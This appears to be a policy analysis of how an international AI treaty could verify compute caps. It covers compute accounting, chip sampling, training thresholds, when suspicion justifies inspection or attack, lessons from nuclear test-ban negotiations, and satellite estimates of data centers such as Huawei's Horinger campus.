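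Compute accounting compares the work that known chips could have done with the work their owner has declared. If the two nearly match, no room remains for a large secret run. In the simplest version that Baker and colleagues describe, inspectors first measure how many hours the chips were active, for instance with tamper-evident electricity meters on the servers. They then check the owner's declarations and convert the declared work into chip-hours:

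chip-hours accounted for = declared FLOP ÷ (top speed in FLOP per hour × assumed utilization)

Suppose a data center runs 10,000 H100s for 30 days, or 7.2 million chip-hours. The owner declares 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP of work, all of it running existing models for customers. If the chips run at 40% utilization, that work would take 6.25 million chip-hours. The remaining 950,000 chip-hours would be enough for a secret training run of about 1.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is above the limit in MIRI's draft agreement.

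But the owner may be honest. If the chips ran at 35% utilization, they would have needed all 7.2 million chip-hours to do the declared work, so inspectors cannot tell from the declaration alone whether the owner is inefficient or dishonest. Baker and colleagues propose that inspectors assume high utilization, so that nobody can hide a training run by pretending to be inefficient, and then help honest owners reach it. They note that real utilization ranges from below 1% to around 90%, depending on the task, the hardware and the software. Inspectors would therefore need a separate estimate for each kind of work rather than a single figure for every data center.

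Inspectors can also use power readings to estimate how many operations the chips performed. They multiply the energy used by the number of operations per unit of energy, a rate that varies with the task and even with the temperature. Wasil and colleagues propose a rougher estimate for a whole data center, though it might reveal only large violations. Alternatively, inspectors can check whether a chip's power use or network traffic shows the pattern characteristic of the declared work, although an owner might learn to imitate that pattern.

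All three methods rely on truthful declarations, so inspectors also re-run random samples of the declared work on computers that both sides trust. Re-running a stretch of training should change the model's weights in nearly the same way the owner claimed. An owner might fake results that pass this test, so inspectors would need further checks on the data and code. Re-running also requires access to some of a developer's most valuable secrets.

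Scher and Thiergart describe a cruder method that avoids this access. Large training runs need fast connections among many chips, while a model that answers questions in text can run on a small group. Inspectors could divide a data center into groups of, say, 128 chips, with fast connections inside each group and only slow ones to the outside. The owner could still serve customers but would find it very hard to train a large model. Inspectors would check the cables and switches without seeing any code. However, slow connections could also rule out legitimate services that handle images or video, and the limit would be less effective against new training methods, which might need less communication.

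### What existing hardware allows

The two main surveys of verification seem to disagree about how much is possible today. Scher and Thiergart think that, given enough political will, states could probably verify many agreements even if they had to do so very soon. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, a report from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, Harack, Trager and colleagues judge that states could not verify rules on data center computations today but could after five years of serious effort.

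Most of this difference comes from what each survey assumes about access. Scher and Thiergart stress that inspectors who can enter a data center often don't need advanced technology. They estimate that states could set up a chip register and physical inspections in less than a year. Harack and colleagues deliberately assume harder conditions: training works almost as well when spread over many small sites, algorithms improve quickly, and militaries and intelligence agencies use AI for work that they must keep secret even while a treaty regulates it. Under those conditions, a state might refuse to let foreign inspectors near its chips or code.

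Harack and colleagues agree with Scher and Thiergart on much of what engineers would have to build. Harack and colleagues outline a scheme that needs special-purpose verification devices inside data centers, plus a separate data center that both sides have verified and that can run checks without leaking secrets. Scher and Thiergart also call for a mutually trusted data center, and they favor a secure processor that sits beside an AI chip in a tamper-proof box and monitors it. They estimate that the processor would take one to two years to develop and another year to mass-produce and fit to existing chips. Designing the same security into the AI chips themselves would take longer.

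Progress since then appears to have been slow. In November 2025 Scher and colleagues knew of no significant advance toward secure monitoring inside chips and still expected it to take two to five years. According to MIRI's March 2026 *Summary* of the 2024 report, chip security is still not designed to stop a well-resourced attacker from extracting the secret key that identifies a chip.

A limit on holdings is therefore much closer to being verifiable than a limit on training, at least for clusters that inspectors can find. Parties that wanted to limit training immediately would have to accept intrusive inspection, slow connections between chips, or idle hardware. The MIRI draft includes idle hardware as a fallback, requiring owners to switch off a cluster if inspectors cannot tell what it is doing.

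### Where to set the limit

A cap needs a number so that inspectors can decide whether a party has complied. A treaty that banned "dangerous" training would leave the parties arguing about what is dangerous, though Hendrycks and Khoja defend that kind of vagueness in a deterrent threat. Inspectors also need the number to decide how thorough to be, because it determines which clusters are too small to matter.

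Scher and colleagues cite the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons. Their own draft sets four thresholds, which they present as best guesses:

| Threshold | What follows above it |
|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP in a training run | A ban |
| 10²³ FLOP in post-training, meaning further training of an existing model | A ban |
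| 10²² FLOP in a training run | Advance reporting, approval and monitoring |
| 16 H100-equivalents in one cluster | A move to a declared and monitored facility |

The thresholds were chosen to fit together. An unregistered cluster of 16 H100s, using 8-bit numbers at 50% utilization, would need about a week to reach the reporting threshold of 10²² FLOP and two years to reach the ban at 10²⁴. A group of enthusiasts could therefore pass the reporting threshold but would struggle to reach the ban. A data center with 100,000 H100s could reach it in less than three hours.

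These limits are severe, since between 50 and 100 models had already used more than 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025, including DeepSeek's V3 at about 3 × 10²⁴. Scher and colleagues want to halt progress toward superintelligence, possibly for decades, and they set the ban's threshold low to allow for improvements in algorithms. A treaty that aimed only to oversee the most advanced projects could set its thresholds much higher. Baker and colleagues suggest that monitoring might then cover only operations with hundreds of thousands of chips, so inspectors could skip most of the search for small clusters.

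### How well compute stands in for capability

Governments would cap FLOP to limit what AI systems can do. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit capabilities directly, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it. A developer can estimate FLOP in advance, and an inspector can check it. However, the same number of FLOP produces more capability every year.

Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of capability has fallen by a factor of three each year. If that continues, a limit meant to hold capability constant has to shrink at the same rate:

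limit after *n* years = 10²⁴ ÷ 3ⁿ FLOP

If algorithms keep improving at the estimated rate, a training cap of 10²⁴ FLOP would have to fall to about 3.7 × 10²² FLOP after three years to remain as strict. If the parties left it unchanged, a legal run by then could match one that takes 2.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP now. The threshold for clusters would also have to fall, from 16 H100-equivalents to less than one, and inspectors would eventually be looking for individual machines. Algorithmic progress might slow under a cap, because researchers use large amounts of computing power to discover better algorithms. But it can also jump: by the same estimate, the invention of the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation required by a factor of about seven.

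Post-training also weakens the measure, because developers can greatly improve a finished model with further training that often uses much less computation than the original run. Anyone can download the weights of many powerful models, so a treaty cannot undo their original training. The MIRI draft therefore sets a separate, lower limit for post-training.

A model can also perform better if it computes for longer when someone uses it. OpenAI's o-series, which began in 2024, made this approach prominent with models that work through a long chain of reasoning before they answer. A limit on training does not restrict such use, so much of an intelligence recursion could take place in a data center that had passed every check for secret training. A limit on chip holdings is more effective here, because running many copies of a model for a long time takes many chips.

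Scher and colleagues acknowledge that inspectors would find dangerous use of an existing model much harder to detect than the training of a new one. Their draft concentrates on training because they hope to stop training before any model is dangerous to run. They based that hope on the models of August 2025, and it has become harder to defend as models have improved.

The simplest remedy is to let the threshold change. The MIRI draft lets a technical body change a threshold immediately if delay would be a security risk, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the United States and China both approve it. To set a new threshold, the body needs to know how fast algorithms are improving, so the draft provides for tests of models trained with between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP. These tests would show whether developers were getting more capability from the same amount of computation. Such tests are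 unreliable, and MIRI wrote in 2026 that capabilities were still growing faster than evaluators' ability to measure them.

Parties could also slow the growth of computing power by limiting how many chips factories make each year. The draft allows for this, and Baker and colleagues consider it a costly way to gain time.

The most drastic proposal is to restrict research. The MIRI draft would ban work on better general training methods and more efficient AI chips, and it would limit larger training runs to a list of approved techniques. Scher and colleagues think such bans are normally a bad idea but that this one is unavoidable. The restrictions would greatly increase what inspectors have to know. Inspectors would have to follow the work of thousands or tens of thousands of researchers, largely through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence, because measuring power use would not reveal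 a new algorithm.

Baker and colleagues doubt that any agreement can keep a fixed level of computation or capability out of reach indefinitely. They would use verification to monitor the most advanced systems, so that governments can understand new capabilities and prepare defenses before they become cheap and widespread. Scher and colleagues answer that some dangers, such as engineered pathogens, may favor the attacker no matter how long defenders have to prepare.

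## How much error can each arrangement bear?

A state that watches its rival's AI work may see a threat or violation that does not exist (a false alarm) or fail to notice one that does (a miss). If it reacts to fainter signs, it will miss less but raise more false alarms. The right balance depends mainly on what the state does after an alarm, because a mistaken missile strike kills people and may start a war, while a mistaken inspection mostly wastes a few days.

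### When to act on a suspicion

Suppose a government puts the probability of a real threat at p. If it acts and there was no threat, it pays the cost of a false alarm, C_F. If it waits and the threat was real, it pays the cost of a miss, C_M. On average:

cost of acting = (1 − p) × C_F

cost of waiting = p × C_M

Acting is cheaper when the first cost is smaller than the second. Solving for p gives the rule:

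act if p > C_F ÷ (C_F + C_M)

Suppose a miss does 100 units of harm and attacking an innocent site does 50. The government should then attack only when p exceeds 50 ÷ 150, or one third. If the next step is a challenge inspection, a short-notice visit to a site that another party finds suspicious, a mistake might do only 1 unit of harm. The government should then ask for the visit when p exceeds 1 ÷ 101, or about 1%. These figures are illustrative, since nobody has measured the real harms.

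An inspectorate working at that threshold could find nothing on 99 visits out of 100 and still have been right to make them all. At the threshold for attack, two strikes out of three would hit an innocent site. A government that finds this intolerable really thinks a mistaken attack costs more than 50, and the result moves a good deal with the costs:

| Next step | C_F | C_M | Probability needed |
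|---|---|---|---|
| Attack | 10 | 100 | 9% |
| Attack | 50 | 100 | 33% |
| Attack | 200 | 100 | 67% |
| Attack | 900 | 100 | 90% |
| Attack | 50 | 1,000 | 5% |
| Challenge inspection | 1 | 100 | 1% |
| Challenge inspection that exposes secrets | 10 | 100 | 9% |

The threshold depends only on the ratio of the two costs. A government that regards a rival's superintelligence as the end of its independence will set C_M very high, and very thin evidence will then be enough to justify an attack under the rule. In *Trust, but P(verify)*, an essay on nuclear lessons for AI written with James McKeon, Panda (2026) warns against this kind of worst-case thinking but also explains why governments find it hard to avoid when a technology could do so much damage. The rule partly limits the effect of such thinking because attacking a nuclear power by mistake could also be a catastrophe, and if both costs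 rise a hundredfold, the threshold does not change.

The rule also makes attacks look better than they are, because it assumes that attacking a real threat removes the danger and causes no harm. Retaliation might cause a harm of 50 whether or not the threat was real. Attacking would then make sense only if the probability of a real threat were above one half. If the attack also averted only half the threatened harm, its benefit would be at most 50, so even certainty that the threat was real would not justify it. Abecassis's expectation that most sabotage merely causes delay therefore matters as much as any doubt about the intelligence. Inspections have a similar weakness, since finding a violation averts harm only if somebody then stops it.

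### What a single alarm justifies

Suppose a monitoring method flags 90% of the sites that break a limit and 5% of those that comply. If 20 out of 1,000 sites are breaking the limit, the method flags 18 of them, along with 49 of the 980 compliant sites. A flagged site therefore has a 27% chance of breaking the limit (18 ÷ 67), even though the method sounds accurate.

In the two cases above, a 27% chance that a site is in violation is more than enough to justify inspecting it, but not attacking it. Inspectors who visited all 67 sites would find 18 violators and inconvenience 49 innocent owners. An attacker who struck all 67 would do more harm by mistake (49 × 50 = 2,450) than it prevented (18 × 100 = 1,800). To attack responsibly, a state would need better evidence, probably from inside the projects, because, as Arnold argued, chips and buildings are poor indicators of progress.

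An inspection also gives the state some of the evidence it lacked about the site, which tends to correct a false alarm. After a strike, the state may never learn whether it was right. Covert sabotage is less drastic than a missile strike but has the same problem, because corrupting a rival's training data does not show what the rival was training.

Arrangements for confirming a cap can therefore put several mild steps before any severe one. Baker and colleagues suggest that when findings are ambiguous, inspectors first ask for clarification and then investigate the site. If doubts remain, they could demand more intrusive checks there, then a temporary pause in the cluster's work, and finally partial penalties. Each step does more harm than the last if the suspicion is wrong, so each needs stronger evidence.

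Scher and colleagues provide for rulings on ambiguous cases within hours or days. They hope this is fast enough for parties to wait for a decision before taking protective action. They also allow for false alarms in their draft, since a party can complain that another has misused protective action. The council that rules on violations can order extra monitoring or require a party to give up hardware.

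A low threshold for inspections works only while inspections remain a small burden. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker 2023), an earlier study by the RAND paper's lead author, roughly estimates that inspecting the chips used for the largest AI projects would cause no more expense and disruption to work, or not much more, than states already accept for nuclear inspections. The estimate leaves out the secrets an inspector might carry away, which could easily be the larger burden.

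### Checking a sample

Inspectors can't examine every chip in a large country, but they can check some at random. Suppose a party has misreported a fraction f of its declared chips, perhaps by listing working chips as broken. One chip picked at random is correctly reported with probability 1 − f, and n of them are all correct with probability (1 − f)ⁿ. So the chance of finding at least one misreported chip is:

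1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If the party has misreported 1% of its chips, 300 checks will find at least one about 95% of the time. Smaller fractions need many more checks:

| Share of declared chips misreported | Checks for a 95% chance of finding one |
|---|---|
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 |

The size of the stock hardly affects these numbers, which makes sampling attractive but a little misleading. One percent of 10,000 chips is 100 chips, while one percent of a million is 10,000, enough for a large training run. The risk to a treaty depends on the number of chips available for cheating, so inspectors have to detect a smaller misreported fraction in a country that owns more chips. To catch 1,000 misreported chips in a stock of a million, they would need about 3,000 checks.

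The formula also assumes that inspectors recognize every misreported chip they check. If they recognize one only half the time, 300 checks at f = 1% succeed about 78% of the time instead of 95%. Inspectors must choose chips at random from the whole register, because a cheat would probably put its misreported chips in one building. If inspectors visited five buildings out of 100 and checked every chip there, they would have a 5% chance of choosing the right building, however many chips they checked.

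Sampling also produces false alarms. If honest clerks enter the wrong serial number for one chip in 500, a sample of 300 will contain at least one error about 45% of the time, so nearly half of all honest parties would fail a test that allowed no mistakes. That rate is tolerable only if a mismatch leads to nothing more serious than a request for the delivery records.

Sampling cannot reveal chips that a party never declared, because inspectors draw the sample from the register of declared chips. A party that honestly reports a million chips and hides another 50,000 will pass every check. Baker recounts that the early system for preventing the spread of nuclear weapons likewise concentrated on declared facilities and repeatedly failed to detect undeclared ones. Iraq came close to a bomb despite inspections, although it and the other states with undeclared facilities either gave up or were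 discovered before building one.

### Shavit's proposal of 2023

The first detailed plan to check AI training by sampling was Yonadav Shavit's *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), named after a 2022 DeepMind language model. The plan has three parts. Software built into each AI chip occasionally saves a snapshot of the weights held in the chip's memory for inspectors to retrieve later. The developer keeps detailed enough records of each training run to prove how it produced those weights. Governments follow chips through the supply chain so that nobody can amass a large untracked stock.

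Inspectors then choose chips at random, retrieve the snapshots and ask the owner to account for them. A large run occupies many chips for a long time and leaves traces on many of them, so a modest sample should include at least one chip with traces. Shavit calculated how many chips inspectors would need to sample for a 90% chance of catching a violation. In a simplified version, a party with 100,000 chips uses 2,000 of them for a secret run, and each of the 2,000 has saved a snapshot. Inspectors would need to sample 114 chips. If the run used only 200 chips, they would need to sample 1,151.

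The method thus works best against the biggest runs, which Shavit most wanted to catch. It deliberately excludes consumer devices and depends on the third part of the plan to deal with untracked chips.

Later work kept the idea of sampling but relied on it less. The main doubt is whether the chip's records can be trusted, because an owner who could alter the chip's software could stop it from saving a snapshot, and its record would then look innocent when sampled. Baker and colleagues cite Intel's count of 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in Intel's and AMD's processor security technologies. They treat the chip's records as only one of six layers of verification, and would also inspect chips at random for signs that an owner has tampered with them.

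Scher and Thiergart would begin sampling earlier, at the factory. If a treaty relied on features built into chips, inspectors might have to evaluate the design and then test a few randomly chosen finished chips to confirm that they matched it. Otherwise, a manufacturer could build in a way around the rules before any chip reached a data center.

Shavit's 90% is only the chance of catching one kind of violation, on chips that inspectors know about and can trust to keep records.

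### "Adequate" and "effective" verification

A government still has to decide whether a 90% chance of detection is good enough. Arms-control negotiators have usually answered that it depends on what a violator could gain before anyone noticed. In the 1970s the United States considered a treaty adequately verifiable if American monitoring would detect any militarily significant Soviet cheating early enough for an effective response. A timely response is meant to deny the violator the benefit of cheating. Similarly, Panda explains that international nuclear inspections aim for timely detection of the diversion of a significant quantity of nuclear material, which leaves room to overlook a few grams.

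Harold Brown, President Jimmy Carter's defense secretary, used this standard to defend SALT II, a treaty limiting Soviet and American long-range nuclear weapons. Brown told the Senate that the United States would discover militarily significant cheating in time to act, and that cheating small enough to escape notice would hardly be worth the political risk. *The politics of verification*, a 1985 study from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, traces how this argument lost favor.

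One senator, questioning Brown, compared adequate verification to a husband being "adequately faithful" to his wife. Some critics wanted treaties enforced like contracts. They argued that a small violation might have no military importance, but that ignoring it would weaken the demand for compliance in larger matters. A more suspicious group held that a lack of evidence of cheating proved nothing, and pointed out that Americans had never found anything the Soviets had successfully hidden. SIPRI calls this a tautology and observes that no monitoring system can prove the complete absence of cheating.

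The Reagan administration replaced "adequate" verification with "effective" verification and said it wanted to reduce ambiguous situations as well as detect real threats. Its supporters had a substantive complaint, which the Heritage Foundation's *The Verification Issue* set out. The paper argued that Soviet violations had often been militarily significant and that the prospect of detection had not deterred them. It cited the SS-25, a new intercontinental missile. If that was right, Brown's argument had failed by its own standard.

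Critics of weak verification also think a miss does more harm than the undetected weapons alone. A state that wrongly believes a treaty has removed a threat may stop looking for other ways to reduce it, according to an argument in The Foreign Service Journal (2009), and a rival that notices the weakness has a new reason to cheat. In the decision rule, both effects raise C_M and so lower the level of suspicion at which a government should investigate.

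Stricter monitoring also has drawbacks. Closer observation picks up more innocent activity that looks odd, and SIPRI argues that where two states already distrust each other, an accusation leaves some suspicion behind even after a full explanation. Its *Conclusion* favors the older standard, detecting militarily significant violations in time to respond, as the only one that can keep a verification system working. It adds that the two standards stood for different military doctrines. Only people who thought a slight advantage in nuclear weapons was meaningless could accept some undetected cheating.

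In 1988, when the Reagan administration asked the Senate to approve a treaty banning intermediate-range missiles, its adviser Paul Nitze defined effective verification as being able to detect a militarily significant violation in time to respond and deny the other side the benefit. This was very close to the definition of "adequate" verification that the administration had earlier rejected, although the new treaty required far more intrusive inspections.

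The standard still doesn't supply a number. SIPRI contrasts a government that demands a 90% chance of detection with one that thinks 30% would deter a cheat. A simple calculation shows how both could be right. If a party gains G from successful cheating and loses L when caught, cheating stops paying once the chance of detection exceeds:

G ÷ (G + L)

If the penalty for cheating is three times the gain, a 25% chance of detection is enough to deter it. If the gain is nine times the penalty, inspectors need a 90% chance. SIPRI warns that such models are too simple to settle real disputes, but the calculation suggests why AI might need stricter checks than nuclear arms did. An extra missile added little to an arsenal of thousands, whereas Hendrycks and colleagues think a secret training run might decide which state dominates the others.

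Even a sensible verification standard can be hard to defend in public. SIPRI describes a proposed ban on producing nuclear explosive material that would have counted as adequately verifiable if monitors could detect secret production equal to 10% of the American stockpile over ten years. Production on that scale would hardly have changed the military balance, but it would have been enough for at least 1,000 nuclear weapons, which would have been hard to explain to a skeptical Senate. Advocates of an AI treaty would face the same difficulty if they had to defend a sampling plan that might miss 10,000 chips in a million.

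### Three inspections or seven

In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were trying to ban all nuclear tests. Instruments abroad could detect explosions in the atmosphere, but they could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, so inspectors would have to visit the site of a suspicious tremor. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered three visits a year, and the United States asked for seven.

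The number of inspections the United States asked for had been falling for years. A chronology in Time records that Moscow first proposed three inspections in August 1960, when the United States was suggesting 20, and withdrew the offer in November 1961, complaining of "NATO spies." In late 1962 the American negotiator Arthur Dean discussed numbers informally with a Soviet deputy foreign minister, without an interpreter. According to the U.S. State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII*, the Soviets believed afterward that Washington would accept two to four, and Khrushchev wrote to President Kennedy to agree. Dean insisted that he had said eight to ten. In a letter to Khrushchev reproduced by The American Presidency Project, Kennedy described eight to ten as a large concession, since the United States had previously wanted 12 to 20. By February 1963 the United States was asking for seven.

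Better seismology probably explains some of this decline, but not why the Americans stopped at seven inspections. They said they needed that many to make sure nobody was hiding underground tests below five kilotons, but The Harvard Crimson reported in March 1963 that advances in detection had made the insistence on inspections look unwarranted.

Neither three nor seven inspections could have given certainty. If, for illustration, 50 tremors a year looked suspicious and one was a bomb, three inspections chosen at random would find it 6% of the time and seven would find it 14% of the time. Inspectors would do better by choosing the most suspicious tremors, and even a small chance of exposure might deter a government from testing. But a state willing to settle for seven inspections was already accepting a great deal of doubt.

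Khrushchev regarded more than three inspections as tantamount to spying, so Moscow saw each extra visit as harmful whether or not it found anything. Washington worried more about missing a test. One government can use the decision rule to decide when to act, based on its own estimate of these harms, but a treaty needs a number that both governments can accept while they disagree about them.

They never found one. On July 15, 1963, Khrushchev told American and British negotiators that he would no longer permit any inspections. The three countries turned to a treaty that didn't require them, and on August 5 they signed a ban on tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and underwater. Underground testing remained legal, and that month American agencies began preparing for more powerful underground tests.

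### Acceptable doubt in an AI agreement

Mark Daley, the chief AI officer of Western University in Canada, applies this history to AI in *Proving the Negative*, an August 2026 article in War on the Rocks. He points out that the two sides also disagreed about other matters in 1963, including how inspections would work. But he treats both numbers as political judgments about how much doubt a government should accept, rather than as figures derived from seismograph readings.

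Daley imagines an agreement between the United States and China under which each must declare any training run above a certain size and allow it to be monitored. This is more modest than a cap, because both could continue to build larger models. They would still have to agree on how large a hidden run the monitors must detect, with what probability and how soon. They would also need a rule for adding up the compute used in a run that a developer had spread over several sites. Engineers could estimate how often a given method would fail, but they couldn't tell either government what failure rate to accept.

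Opponents of an agreement could exploit this. In the test-ban debates, scientists knew that a country could muffle an underground explosion by setting it off in a large enough cavity, but nobody was sure how practical this was. People who disliked the ban assumed it would be easy, while supporters stressed the difficulties. Daley expects similar fights over AI, in which some objections will expose real faults and others will demand an impossible level of proof in order to defeat the agreement.

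More broadly, he argues that these problems worsen one another. A state that fears espionage restricts what inspectors can see, which leaves more doubt about compliance. Domestic opponents use that doubt to demand a higher standard. Meeting it requires more access, which revives the fear of espionage. AI makes the cycle worse because the tools that could find a prohibited run in a stream of data could also extract military or commercial secrets from it. Better monitoring might therefore make an agreement harder to reach.

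The nuclear record gives some reason to doubt that the cycle always runs this way. Baker finds that the strongest systems of nuclear verification all grew out of weaker ones. The two superpowers, for instance, accepted inspections of intermediate-range missiles before inspections of the more important long-range ones. The strongest systems in wide use have had no known major failures. Experience with limited inspections seems to have made governments less afraid of being inspected. This took decades, though, and Daley doubts that AI negotiators will have that long.

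Daley would try to slow the cycle by limiting what monitoring reveals beyond whether a government is complying, and by testing possible ways to cheat before negotiating positions become fixed. Governments would agree in advance on which kinds of cheating to test, have independent teams repeat the work, and publish a range of uncertainty with each result. If details of the tests would help someone cheat, a trusted panel could keep the methods secret and release only its conclusions. The tests could reduce disagreement about how likely a monitoring system is to miss a violation, but each government would still have to judge how much harm a missed violation or a false alarm would do.

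## How complete must the picture be?

A state that relies on being able to strike its rival's AI project can often leave some of the rival's chips unfound, as long as it can hit enough of them to wreck the project. Confirming a compute cap requires accounting for nearly all the chips, because a small uncounted stock may be enough to break the limit. Strike-readiness also requires a nearly complete count if the rival could run the feared project on undiscovered chips.

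### A rival with a million chips

Suppose a rival holds one million H100-equivalents under a cap of 10²⁶ FLOP per training run. At 40% of its top 16-bit speed, one H100 would need about 2.9 million days to do that much computation, so about 7,900 of them, or 0.8% of the rival's stock, could do it in a year. Inspectors who accounted for 99% of the chips would miss 10,000, which the rival could use to break the cap in less than ten months.

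The smallest uncounted share that could break the cap is:

cap in FLOP ÷ (chips held × FLOP per chip per day × days available)

| Cap on one training run | Time available | Uncounted H100s needed | Share of one million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 100 days | 29,000 | 2.9% |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 1 year | 7,900 | 0.8% |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 2 years | 4,000 | 0.4% |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 1 year | 790 | 0.08% |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 1 year | 79 | 0.008% |

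A stricter cap lowers the share in proportion. Under a ban at 10²⁴ FLOP, the level in MIRI's draft treaty, 79 chips would be enough, which would fit in ten ordinary eight-chip servers. A larger stock also lowers the share, since 7,900 chips are 0.8% of a million and 0.08% of ten million. The rival might also need fewer chips than these figures assume. If it used 8-bit numbers and reached 50% utilization, about 3,200 chips could finish the 10²⁶ FLOP run in a year.

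Now suppose there is no treaty and the other side relies on the threat of attack. It has found 900,000 of the rival's chips and missed 100,000. The project it fears would occupy all one million for 100 days. If an attack disabled the 900,000, the rival would need 1,000 days, or nearly three years, to complete the project on its remaining chips. The threat is therefore still serious even though the attacker missed a tenth of the chips. Under the cap, by contrast, the same 100,000 chips could complete a forbidden run every 29 days.

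### When the project fits in the hidden part

That result depends on the project needing most of the rival's chips. If it needs only 100,000, an attacker who can reach 90% of the rival's computing power may still be unable to reach the project. The attacker's chance of reaching it isn't necessarily 90% either, because the rival chooses where to put it and, if it expects sabotage, will put its most valuable work where its enemy is least likely to look.

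So an attacker and an inspector both have to rule out a hidden stock of computing power large enough for the project that worries them. A treaty sets that amount for the inspector, and it may be small. The attacker has to estimate how much a bid for dominance would take, which today is probably a large part of what any country has.

As algorithms improve, an attacker can safely miss fewer chips. If the computation needed for a given capability keeps falling by a factor of three each year, a project that needs 300,000 chips today will need 100,000 in a year and about 11,000 in three years. An attacker who could safely overlook 100,000 chips today would have to find nearly all of them three years from now.

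How complete the picture must be depends on which of the two dangers MAIM is meant to prevent worries a government more. One is that a rival will use superintelligence to dominate everyone else, which requires a lead. Better algorithms help large projects as well as small ones, so whoever has the most computing power may keep the most capable systems if the improvements are widely available, as Scher and Thiergart point out. A secret project with 100,000 chips would struggle to overtake an open one with several million. The other danger is that somebody loses control of a superintelligent system, which could happen even in a project that isn't ahead of anyone. A state that mainly fears loss of control therefore needs almost as full a picture as a treaty inspector does.

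An attacker can tolerate the most gaps in its information early on. Companies have built most AI data centers to make money, with little thought of hiding them, and a secret site is slower to build and harder to staff. But a rival that takes the threat seriously has a reason to start building one. The more credible the threat, the less an attacker can rely on a partial list of sites, unless it is willing to threaten something other than the project.

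### Wiesner's argument about deeper cuts

Nuclear arms control has a similar problem. In 1960 Jerome Wiesner, an electrical engineer who soon became President Kennedy's science adviser, argued that a disarmament agreement needs more inspection as the permitted arsenals shrink. If two countries have 1,000 missiles each and one hides another 50, it gains a 5% advantage, which hardly matters. If the treaty has cut both arsenals to 50, the same hidden missiles double its force. This relationship between arsenal size and inspection became known as the Wiesner curve.

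A limit on chip holdings works the same way. An extra 7,900 chips would add less than 1% to the holdings of a country allowed a million, but 79% to those of a country allowed 10,000. Negotiators could therefore start with a generous limit and a rough count, then improve the count before lowering the limit.

Wiesner's scheme is harder to apply to a limit on training than to one on nuclear weapons. Nuclear cuts destroy weapons, so inspectors have fewer left to count as the limit falls. But a training cap can fall from 10²⁶ to 10²⁴ FLOP while the parties keep all their chips and use them to run existing models. Inspectors would then be searching for 79 chips among a million. This is a practical reason for a treaty with a severe training cap to limit the number of chips as well, or at least to gather them in a few places that inspectors can watch.

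### Finding the buildings

A complete picture requires both finding data centers and counting the chips inside them. Outsiders have become fairly good at finding the data centers. Epoch AI, an American research group, keeps a public database of AI data centers. Its *Methodology* estimates that the database covered 46% of the world's AI computing power on December 3, 2026, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 79%. The interval is wide partly because the world total is itself an estimate. In September, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* put the coverage at 44%, from only 86 sites.

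That second number would encourage an attacker, since it suggests that fewer than a hundred sites hold nearly half of the world's AI computing power. But most of those sites are in the United States, so the database is much less complete for the rival country that would concern an American planner. An inspector would be more interested in the other half or so of the world's AI computing power, which the database doesn't cover.

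Some of that half can be found just by looking for it. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that an earlier version of the database covered data centers with about 15% of the leading AI chips because Epoch AI had looked only for large and visible sites. The search usually starts with news reports, company announcements or permits, from which analysts learn roughly where to look. After reading that Amazon was building in Madison County, Mississippi, they found freshly cleared land in satellite images and recognized the buildings because they resembled those at another Amazon site in Indiana. Unlike warehouses, AI data centers usually have rows of cooling units, backup generators and an electrical substation nearby.

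*Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, a Federation of American Scientists study, concludes that ordinary satellite photographs are good for following construction at a known site but poorly suited to discovering an unknown one. In its best example, the Emirati company Khazna announced on April 21, 2025 that the steel structures of its data center in Ajman were complete. A photograph from April 3 shows that builders had not finished the foundations, although the company may have meant something else by "steel structures." At xAI's Colossus data center in Memphis, photographs from an airplane showed 35 gas turbines when the company had been offered permits for 15. In both cases the analysts already knew the site's location, which a government hiding a data center would not disclose.

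Koopmanschap and Barten report that satellites reliably detect data centers that draw more than 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100s, but may miss smaller ones. Scher and Thiergart calculate that 5,000 H100s would draw about 6 megawatts, similar to 5,500 American homes. At that rate, the 7,900 chips in the example would draw about 9.5 megawatts, just under the threshold for reliable detection. The 79 chips that could break the stricter cap would draw less than a tenth of a megawatt, so satellites would probably miss them.

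Even a large AI data center can look ordinary. Amazon's standard data centers have no obvious cooling fans outside, yet one can hold tens of thousands of AI chips, according to Epoch AI. Infrared images may help find buildings that give off unusual amounts of heat. FAS expects useful detail from HotSat-2, a commercial satellite launched in March 2026 that can distinguish heat sources a few meters apart. Epoch AI notes that the many data centers below 100 megawatts could add up to significant computing power, and it is using more satellite images and other data to find them. Baker and colleagues also suggest checking AI data centers for hidden rooms built to house undeclared chips.

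China is particularly hard to search. Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (2026) report in *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* that published estimates of China's total data center capacity differ by a factor of 15. Their own map for the research firm SemiAnalysis shows more than 1,000 facilities totaling over 24 gigawatts. Many of these have little to do with AI, so a secret AI cluster could sit in a building that is already on the map.

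### Counting the chips inside

Huawei's campus at Horinger in Inner Mongolia is one of China's largest AI data centers, and its location is known. Satellite images have recorded it since workers began clearing the land in October 2023. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* dates the opening of the first AI building to about June 2025 and the next three to May, August and December 2026.

The number of chips is much less certain. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, estimate that the three buildings running by November had the computing power of 81,000 H100s, with a 90% confidence interval from 36,000 to 141,000. They reached that number through a chain of inferences:

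1. They excluded one zone of the campus because its buildings had too few cooling towers for powerful AI chips.
2. They measured and counted the cooling units on the remaining buildings, and estimated how much heat these could remove and therefore how much power the computers could use.
3. They looked for signs that each building was running, such as water vapor above the towers and colored smears that moving fans leave in satellite images.
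4. They assumed that Huawei had filled each building with the chips it was selling about four months before the building opened.

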